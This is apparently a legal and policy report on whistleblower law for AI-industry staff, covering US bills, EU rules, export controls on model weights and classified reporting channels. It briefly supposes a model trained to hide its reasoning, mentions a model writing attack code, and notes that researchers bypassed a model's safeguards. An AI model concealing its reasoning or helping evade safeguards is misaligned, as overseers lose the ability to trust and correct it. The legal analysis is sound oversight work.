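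Double back pay may be worth less than it seems, because AI companies pay their staff largely in shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which Anthropic engineers' median total pay is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The bill does not mention equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call the case law on unvested shares unsettled and want Congress to mention equity explicitly in the bill. In his dispute with OpenAI, Kokotajlo risked losing even his vested shares until the company backed down.

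The bill would also bar any contract from waiving these rights. But it protects only a "lawful act", and it leaves unclear whether handing a confidential test report to a regulator is lawful. A company could argue that the employee broke trade-secret law and so had no protection.

#### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to delete these four words, leaving a right to report a substantial and specific danger. The statute for federal employees uses almost the same phrase for dangers, and judges have been interpreting it for three decades. No federal whistleblower statute has ever made protection depend on whether the employer responded appropriately, and the bill does not define what counts as appropriate. Gitau and colleagues expect that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate,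 while the company could point to any measure it had taken, however cosmetic.

The double burden is lighter than they suggest, because the bill protects reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation. An employee would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But a belief about what is appropriate needs to rest on some standard, and the industry has few. When OpenAI's executives answered the two employees, they said the tests had to move as quickly as possible. Many people would call that a failure to respond appropriately, while a company's lawyers would call it a decision about acceptable risk.

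The wording causes a worse problem when a danger is new. Suppose a tester discovers that a model can shut down a power grid and tells her manager a few hours later. The company has not yet failed to respond to the danger, because it has had no time to. Read literally, the bill would not protect this first report, which a responsible company needs most.

Deleting the phrase would improve the bill. Without it, an employee could go to Congress about a danger that the company had found and was already fixing, but an unnecessary report does little harm compared with a missed warning, and the words "substantial and specific" already exclude vague fears. Even with the phrase, the bill would improve on current federal law, and the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, singles out the same category as particularly significant because it covers dangers that lawmakers have not yet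 prohibited.

#### The narrower draft of 2026

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, for comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft copies most of the earlier bill's whistleblower rules, including who may receive reports, the remedies and the ban on waivers. But it drops the category of security vulnerabilities and limits an "AI violation" to a violation of federal law.

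The draft may also protect warnings about dangers that break no law, through a cross-reference. It covers any "lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the statute for federal employees, one of which includes a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress wrote those paragraphs for government employees, so a court would have to decide how they apply to an engineer at a private company. An employee deciding whether to risk her job should not have to guess how a court would rule. If the drafters meant to protect warnings about lawful dangers, they could state that in one sentence.

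The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It exempts laws of general application, so New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 would remain enforceable. SB 53's protection for covered employees might not, because it applies only to AI developers. The company could argue that this protection is blocked along with the rest of SB 53, while the employee could argue that it regulates retaliation, not development. The draft would replace some of the blocked state duties with federal ones, and employees could report breaches of those federal duties.

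On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a smaller bill that came out of the draft, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The announcement lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, but does not mention whistleblowers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred the bill to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One co-sponsor reportedly wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models, prompted by the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

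### Reports that are part of the job

Safety researchers and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, are paid to report dangers and do so every week. Lawyers call this "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that such reports don't count as whistleblowing because they are part of the job.

Excluding reports made as part of the job would remove protection from the people most likely to find a danger, just when they report it. The employer's argument for this exclusion has some logic, because a company might fear that it could never dismiss a bad tester if every test report counted as whistleblowing. But the usual burden of proof already lets an employer win by showing that it would have dismissed the tester for poor work anyway.

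California's section 1102.5 protects a disclosure whether or not making it is part of the employee's duties, and New York's section 740 has a similar rule. SB 53's new section does not address disclosures made as part of an employee's duties, but it protects only employees whose responsibilities include the risk of critical safety incidents, so a court that excluded reports made in the course of that work would leave very little protected. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not address the issue either, and it has no similar definition of covered employees to guide a court. Under the statute for federal employees, those whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must meet an extra requirement to prove retaliation. Ganz and Koch advise legislators to expressly protect disclosures made as part of an employee's duties, without any extra requirement.

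### The European Union: necessity and public disclosure

European law is clearest on confidential material. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report. An employee of an outside evaluator who learned of a breach through her work would often qualify for protection.

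The report must concern a breach, which the Directive defines broadly. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and an employee may report a reasonable suspicion of a breach that is very likely to happen. Many dangers also count as breaches under the AI Act, because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models adequately. A complaint about poor monitoring fits these duties much better than it fits SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties.

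Unreleased models are a harder case because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that an incident during internal testing breached nothing. The Directive still protects an employee who had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the Directive's scope, even if a court later decides that the exemption applied.

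An employee may report inside the company or go straight to a competent authority, including the European Commission's AI Office, which has its own reporting tool. Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive frees her from liability for breaking a restriction on disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she is reporting. If the information includes trade secrets and she meets the Directive's conditions, the disclosure is also lawful under EU trade-secret law. The authority that receives a trade secret may use it only as far as needed to follow up on the report.

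The necessity test applies separately to each item an employee discloses. An employee reporting that her company skipped a required evaluation, for example, needs the schedule and the message that cancelled the test. If she also attaches the training system's source code, she will struggle to explain why it was necessary, and under the Directive's preamble, protection should not extend to superfluous information. If the training method causes the danger, an outline of the method may count as necessary.

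The Directive also permits disclosure to the public, including through the press, which none of the American statutes or bills discussed here does. The employee must satisfy one of these conditions:

- She reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
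- She has reasonable grounds to fear retaliation if she goes to an authority, or to think that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for instance because it may be colluding with the company.

Stolen weights cannot be recalled, so an employee who discovers that a thief is about to take them could plausibly claim a risk of irreversible damage. She would still have to publish only what was necessary. The Directive does not change the law on classified information, so none of these conditions allows her to reveal a state secret. Member states apply the Directive through their own law, so an engineer in Dublin can rely on it much more easily than a colleague in San Francisco who works on the same model.

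American reformers disagree about whether to copy this part of the Directive. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, who both also worked on that paper, advised against such protection in the same month because they consider it unprecedented in the United States. They are mostly right about private companies, but federal employees already have some protection. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

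### Trade-secret immunity and its gap

For an American employee, the most important rule on confidential material is section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016. It gives her immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She may also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal.

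Under this section, an employee who suspects a crime can show a prosecutor the training code that proves it. She cannot give the code to a journalist, because a journalist is neither an official nor her lawyer. The section also does not excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence.

The immunity depends on a suspected violation of law, and a dangerous model may be lawful. Suppose a company's method for training a model is a trade secret and teaches the model to hide its reasoning, and an employee thinks the method will lead to disaster. The immunity applies if she explains the method to a federal official because she suspects fraud, but not if she does so only because she is frightened.

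SB 53 narrows this gap in California. Section 1833(b) does not require the suspected violation to be federal, so a large developer's breach of its own safety framework, which violates SB 53, should qualify. If a covered employee reports a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects her from retaliation and contract claims, but a state statute cannot grant immunity from a federal trade-secret claim. A short amendment extending section 1833(b) to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger would solve this problem without letting anyone publish a secret.

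Immunity also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked section 1833(b), but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether his purpose qualified for immunity. An employee who relies on the immunity should be able to show what she took, why, and who received it.

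### Confidentiality agreements and the complaint about OpenAI

Employers must mention the trade-secret immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal statute. The penalty is mild, and many employees will never read the clause. An agreement that appears to forbid all disclosure can therefore keep staff from speaking up even when no court would enforce it.

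Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement that witnesses in internal investigations had to sign, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had stopped from contacting its staff.

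In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. Their letter alleged that the company's agreements contained non-disparagement clauses with no exception for the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up SEC whistleblower rewards. The consent requirement was potentially the most damaging, because an employee would have to identify herself to the company before reporting it. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

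The rule would help an employee who believes her company told investors that a model had passed safety tests it had failed, but not one whose company told investors the truth about a dangerous model. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff of listed companies who report securities fraud or violations of SEC rules.

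Gitau and colleagues want to add a version of Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from impeding reports, to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill's ban on waivers would help an employee after she had reported and the company had retaliated. That rule would let a regulator act against a contract that impedes reporting before it deterred anyone.

### Copying documents as evidence

An employee can have a legal right to tell a regulator about a test report and still lose her job for copying it. American courts usually weigh the employee's need for the document against the employer's interest in keeping it confidential. Two leading discrimination cases had opposite results.

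In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), Kathy Niswander joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she sent them customers' claim files. The files had nothing to do with pay, but she hoped they would help her remember incidents of retaliation. The company fired her for breaching its privacy policy. A federal appeals court ruled for the company, although she worked from home and had obtained the files innocently. The court considered how she obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained, why she handed them over, what the privacy policy covered, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking the policy.

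Joyce Quinlan, a personnel executive at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, copied about 1,800 pages and gave them to her lawyers after the company promoted a man over her. One page was the man's performance appraisal, which her lawyer used when questioning a witness. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court restored a jury award of several million dollars. The court used similar factors and added others, including how much the disclosure disrupted the business and why the employee had copied the document instead of describing it to her lawyer. Under the ruling, the company could lawfully have fired her for taking the documents, but not for her lawyer's use of the appraisal in the lawsuit.

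How much an employee copies can decide a case. Mary Cafasso, who worked for a defence contractor, suspected fraud against the government and copied almost 11 gigabytes of files shortly before she left. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California called her copying vast and indiscriminate and held her to her confidentiality agreement. The court did not decide whether whistleblowers could ever be exempt from such agreements, but said they would have to show why removing the documents was reasonably necessary.

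Suppose an AI tester copies a ten-page evaluation report showing that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. She received the report as part of her job and gives it only to the Attorney General, through a lawyer. It is directly relevant and may be the only record of what management knew. These facts favour her. The company will reply that its policy forbids copying, and that she could have given the Attorney General the report's title and date so that he or she could demand it. Her best answer would be evidence that someone was likely to alter or delete the report. Leaving out the appendix with the model's instructions for making the pathogen would also strengthen her case, because the Attorney General does not need it to open an inquiry.

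If she copies the weights, almost every factor counts against her. Even if her job gives her access to them, it almost certainly does not permit her to make a private copy. The 1,000-gigabyte file from the earlier example is about 90 times the size of what Cafasso took. The company's interest in keeping it secret is extremely strong. The file does not show what the company knew or decided, and the Attorney General could learn more by testing the model on the company's own computers. She could instead preserve the evidence by recording which version of the model she tested and asking the authorities to order the company to keep it.

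An employee who takes confidential documents might also face prosecution. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to charge a school-board clerk who had taken such documents to support her own lawsuit, and held that *Quinlan* gave her no automatic defence. None of these cases involved a danger to the public, and a court might give a whistleblower more leeway than someone suing over a promotion, but it seems very unlikely to excuse taking model weights.

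The EU is more lenient about copying. Its Directive protects an employee from liability for acquiring information unless the way she acquired it was a crime in itself, such as hacking. Under the preamble, she may copy documents to which she has lawful access, or remove them from the premises, even if her contract forbids it. The disclosure must still be necessary, so the Directive would protect an employee who disclosed the evaluation report much more than one who disclosed the weights.

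### What may go to whom

The table covers only law already in force, as it applies to an employee who has the reasonable belief each statute requires. It excludes classified and export-controlled material, which is subject to stricter rules.

| Recipient | Evidence of danger | Algorithmic secrets | Hazardous details | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, or colleague with power to act | Protected if the report qualifies under California, New York or EU law | Low risk if the recipient already has access | Low risk if the recipient already has access | No reason to send a copy |
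| Employee's own lawyer | Usually safe in confidence; copying documents is riskier | Federal immunity if she suspects a violation of law | Safer to describe than to copy | Very hard to justify |
| US regulator or attorney general | California: violations, and catastrophic dangers from covered employees. New York: also lesser dangers | Federal immunity for a suspected violation; uncertain for a lawful danger | No special immunity; safer to describe | Very hard to justify |
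| Member of Congress | New York: yes. California: unclear for lawful dangers | Same federal immunity as for a regulator | No special immunity; safer to describe | Very hard to justify |
| EU authority | Protected for a suspected breach | Lawful if she reasonably thinks it necessary to reveal the breach | Same test, harder to meet | Almost impossible to call necessary |
| Outside evaluator | No general protection without the company's permission | No general protection | No general protection | No general protection |
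| Press or public | EU only, if she meets a condition for public disclosure | EU only, and only what is necessary | EU only, and very hard to call necessary | Almost impossible to call necessary |

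## Export controls and government secrets

Protection from an employer's retaliation does not excuse a federal crime. An employee can meet every condition of a whistleblower statute and still commit a federal offence if her report contains technology whose export the US government restricts or information it has classified.

### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules on technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them, and anyone who wilfully breaks them can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. In the text reproduced in *Technology Definitions*, from the Defense Department agency DTSA, the regulations define technology as information necessary for the development, production, use or repair of an item, or for a few similar purposes. The information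 can take any form, including a conversation, a drawing or a formula.

Most technology can be exported without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. Technology usually needs one because it is on the Commerce Control List, or because of its destination, recipient or intended use. Technology that is not on the list is classified as EAR99 and can be sent to most countries without a licence.

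Sending technology out of the United States in any manner is an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. A release occurs when someone inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or learns it through speech or writing. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled chip design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the engineer has exported the design to India. Explaining it to a permanent resident would not be an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists permanent residents as exempt, along with US citizens and "protected individuals", a category that includes refugees.

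The regulations do not cover information that falls outside their definition of technology, and most warnings fall outside it. Suppose a tester at an American company writes a two-page memo reporting that an unreleased model broke into seven of ten test networks, that she told her managers on 3 March, and that they kept the release date. The memo is not technology because nobody needs it to build or run anything.

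She could also attach two documents. One is an outline of the company's unpublished method for training the model, which probably counts as technology but is not on the control list. The other is a transcript in which the model writes working attack code. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, warns that today's leading models can probably generate technical information that export rules restrict, such as code for a missile guidance system. The control list also covers technology for developing "intrusion software", so the transcript might need a licence.

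### Controls on model weights, 2025–2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US government put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered certain advanced models whose weights the developer had not released. LexBlog, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, gives the threshold as 10²⁶ computing operations in training, the figure California later used in SB 53. The rule required a licence to export such weights anywhere in the world, and it also applied to weights that a company trained abroad on certain American chips.

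The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. An employee who looked up the law in August 2026 would have found a worldwide control on model weights that the government had said it would not enforce.

By then the government had restricted two models by other means. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for a security review of up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter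 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

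The episode began when an American company warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The legal scholar Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the models could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An employee considering a report to the government might reasonably worry that it would have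 the same result.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had regularly sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one to restrict anything so broadly. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, but his order also applied to ordinary users elsewhere, such as an accountant in Canada.

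#### Whether using a model is an export

The legal dispute was over whether a foreigner who types a question into a model and gets an answer has received an export. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

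Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and that the bureau has said merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce might reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule already excludes a comparable case, the machine-readable version of a program, from which programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code. The essay seems right that the order stretched the existing rules. If an employee with direct access to the weights reads them, however, that probably does count as a release.

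On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, but only for Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had first agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The withdrawal did not settle whether using a model remotely is an export.

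#### The position in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally deleted the control-list entry for model weights on 19 November 2026. It also tightened controls on chips and on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, so employees who handle chip designs or computing contracts may face more restrictions.

No entry on the list now covers model weights as such. Companies and employees still cannot send them everywhere, because embargoes and restrictions on military and intelligence users also apply to unlisted technology. Commerce can also send another letter. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". These letters are private, so an employee may not know that her company has received one. It is also unclear whether a letter to the company would bind an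 employee who sent something abroad on her own initiative.

### One report and four recipients

#### A US agency

Under the regulations, the tester can send the memo and both attachments to an official without exporting anything, as long as she and the official are both in the United States and the official is not a foreign person. The tester's nationality doesn't matter, so a Chinese citizen on her team could send the same package.

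The remaining risk is that a foreign contractor at the agency opens the transcript, or an official reads it abroad. The tester can reduce this risk by marking the transcript as possibly export-controlled and sending it separately from the memo, which doesn't need these precautions.

#### A US journalist

Export law treats an American journalist in the United States the same as an American official, although whistleblower law treats them very differently. Giving the transcript to a British journalist who is in the country on a visa might be a deemed export.

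An exclusion for published information may then help, because the regulations don't cover unclassified technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. The exclusion also covers material that a person submits to the editors of an American or foreign newspaper, intending it to be made public if accepted. Other countries can be stricter. In 2012 the Dutch government made a virologist apply for an export licence before he sent a paper on bird flu to an American journal.

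The American exclusion may apply if the tester submits the attack code for publication. It probably does not apply if she shows the code to the British correspondent in confidence and asks her not to print it, even though that is much safer for the public. It is unclear whether someone can "publish" technology that she had no right to disclose. The text does not mention permission, but a prosecutor could argue that it assumes a lawful publisher. Even if the exclusion applies, the company can still sue her for breach of contract or under trade-secret law.

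#### A foreign colleague

Employees often take a warning first to a colleague, who may be a foreign national. The tester can give the memo to any colleague. She can usually share the training method too, because it is not currently on the control list, unless the colleague is a citizen of an embargoed country. Before she shares the transcript, the company would need to check whether the code is on the list and whether sharing it with a citizen of that colleague's country requires a licence. Some companies already hold licences for foreign staff.

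During the June restrictions, an ordinary internal check could have been illegal. Lutnick's order restricted the models but not facts about them, so an American tester at Anthropic could have told a foreign colleague what she had found. But having him repeat the test on Fable 5 would have required a licence. SB 53 protects a report to a colleague who can correct the problem, but it could not have authorised that test.

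#### The EU AI Office

Sending anything that counts as technology from California to the AI Office in Brussels is an ordinary export. The memo again falls outside the rules. The training method would normally not need a licence to be sent to Belgium, but the transcript might. The published-information exclusion does not apply, because the tester is making a confidential report.

Sending unclassified technology with end-to-end encryption does not count as an export if the encryption meets the required standard and nobody deliberately stores the file in a country under a US arms embargo. But if the tester gives an AI Office official the key, knowing that he will open the file, she needs the same authorisation as if she had sent it unencrypted. A separate licence exception covers agencies of cooperating national governments, but it is uncertain whether an office of the European Commission qualifies.

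An engineer in Dublin would face the same difficulty, because US rules still apply to American-origin technology abroad. European whistleblower law may protect her from liability for disclosing what is necessary, but an American court does not have to accept that as a defence. She would do better to send the memo and tell the AI Office which transcript to demand from the company. The company can then apply for any licence it needs.

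### Classified information and the route to Congress

A test score or a date is not controlled technology, but under Executive Order 13526 the government can classify either one if it owns, produces or controls the information and disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. A private company's test result is therefore not classified merely because it is alarming. If an intelligence agency runs the same test, or the company runs it under a classified contract, the result can be classified from the start.

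The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons without saying who must have produced it, so a model's answer about building a bomb might be secret as soon as the model generates it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had assembled from unclassified sources, then dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere. The courts never finally settled whether the law can restrict privately created information.

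Anyone who gives classified defence information to a journalist risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies have a lawful route instead, under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 and later laws. It applies to an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse, a violation of law or a grave deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not to a disagreement over policy. The main steps are as follows:

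1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct in the agencies. She uses a secure room or a classified network, because ordinary email would itself be a violation.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate, with any comments.
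4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees herself. She must first give notice through the inspector general and follow official instructions on how to reach them securely.

An inspector general within a single agency follows a similar procedure, with the head of that agency in the director's place. These steps let a complaint reach elected politicians without passing through anyone who lacks clearance. They also notify the leadership before Congress sees the complaint.

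In 2019 the process failed at the third step. An intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire. Maguire did not forward it within seven days. The Justice Department had advised that it was not an urgent concern, because a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint existed, but not what it contained, and they received it in late September after a public dispute. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. This closes the gap the Justice Department used but does not protect an inspector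 general from dismissal.

In an earlier case, in 2002, several former National Security Agency officials and a congressional staff member told the Defense Department's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on a surveillance programme called Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the agency, helped the investigators. Their classified report largely supported the complaint. In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of the complainants and of Drake, who had also been in contact with a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies in 2010, then accepted a guilty plea to one misdemeanour. His contact with the press makes the case less clear-cut, but the searches show that people who use the official channel can still become targets of a leak investigation.

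Intelligence employees who suffer retaliation generally cannot take the case to court as other workers can. They have to rely on inspectors general and, on appeal, a panel of other inspectors general.

### The air marshal and the agency rule

In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court considered information that was sensitive but not classified. In July 2003 the government briefed air marshals, the armed officers who protect passenger flights, on a possible hijacking plot. A few days later the Transportation Security Administration sent them a text message cancelling their overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, thought the cancellations were dangerous and illegal. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an official in the inspector general's office told him nothing could be done.

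MacLean then told a reporter at MSNBC. After the story appeared, members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed its decision within 24 hours. It learned that MacLean was the source only when he admitted it during a later investigation. In 2006 the agency dismissed him for revealing "sensitive security information", a category that its own regulations defined. The agency had sent the message unencrypted to ordinary phones and had not marked it as sensitive.

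The whistleblower statute for federal employees protects disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even to the press. It excludes disclosures of information that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs, and disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". The government argued that its regulations counted as law, but the Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the statute, so by writing only "law" here it had evidently meant to leave regulations out. The Court noted that otherwise an agency could remove its employees' protection by making a rule against disclosure.

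The government also argued that Congress had passed a statute telling the agency to prohibit disclosures harmful to transport security. The Court replied that the statute itself prohibited nothing, because it let the agency decide what to keep secret. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, thought Congress had required the prohibition and left only the details to the agency. The majority accepted that leaks like MacLean's could endanger the public, but said that changing the rule was up to Congress or the president.

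The same distinction would matter to a federal official who tests AI models. If her agency's regulations merely label the results "sensitive", she could tell a reporter about a substantial and specific danger and probably keep her protection, but she would lose it if the results had been properly classified. The law is less clear on export-controlled details. The bureau's regulations restrict them, but Congress has made it unlawful to violate those regulations, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as a specific statutory prohibition.

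*MacLean* does not protect employees of private AI companies. The 2026 discussion draft borrows two paragraphs of the federal employees' statute that contain the words the Court interpreted, so the case could become relevant to these employees if Congress passed the draft.

### If development became a classified project

Some American advisers have proposed a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is wise.

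Classification would remove most of the reporting options an employee has today. Officials could classify test scores, missed deadlines and the existence of a model, so a memo with no technical details could still be secret. California's Attorney General, a journalist and the EU AI Office could not lawfully receive it without the government's authorisation. Many foreign researchers could not join or stay on the project, so fewer people would be able to notice a problem. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, but an employee who suspects that they have done so still may not publish the information.

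Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separate channels for emergencies and for disagreements. For emergencies, she would adapt CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a message but only the National Security Agency could transmit it, and the messages took priority over less urgent traffic. An AI project would have to let contractors write them as well. Whoever controlled transmission could also block a warning, so the rules would need to require the agency to send every message that met a stated test.

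She proposes a dissent channel that has to resolve disputes, not just pass objections upwards. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff can challenge a technical decision before a three-person panel, ideally made up of experts from outside their chain of command, and can appeal the result. In the AI project, the panel could come from an internal audit team. Because fear of retaliation has often deterred staff from using such channels, objectors could remain anonymous by having a surrogate argue their case.

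The surrogate would protect employees less well when few people have seen the safety result they describe. One of 200 researchers who have seen a result can object without revealing who she is, but if need-to-know access has limited it to four people, describing it almost identifies her. Sharing safety findings more widely would make her harder to identify.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, but extending the pause beyond a short period would need senior approval. She recognises that a saboteur could use this power to slow the project. Her alternative is to let staff request a pause and require another team to review the request quickly. Letting staff halt the run themselves seems preferable when the pause lasts an hour, because a false alarm would do little harm and a request might go unread.

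Existing law would only partly protect people who used these channels. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints has said it is "untested" whether statutory protection covers dissent channels. A separate statute covers employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, but it excludes contractors working for the intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, because the timing and probability of AI risks are hard to establish.

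Under her plan, reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, and internal audit and risk teams, but not to Congress. Staff might try to reach Congress through the intelligence whistleblower route, but that route covers intelligence activities, and training a general-purpose model at a Department of Energy laboratory might not count as one. The law creating the project would need to give staff and contractors their own secure route to a congressional committee.

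## Public warnings and the risk of spreading hazardous information

An employee who reports a danger to an official and hears nothing back may decide to tell the public. Publicity can make a company act faster than an agency can. But attackers can read a published warning too, and it can't be taken back, so even a true and well-meant warning can make the danger worse.

### How a true warning can do harm

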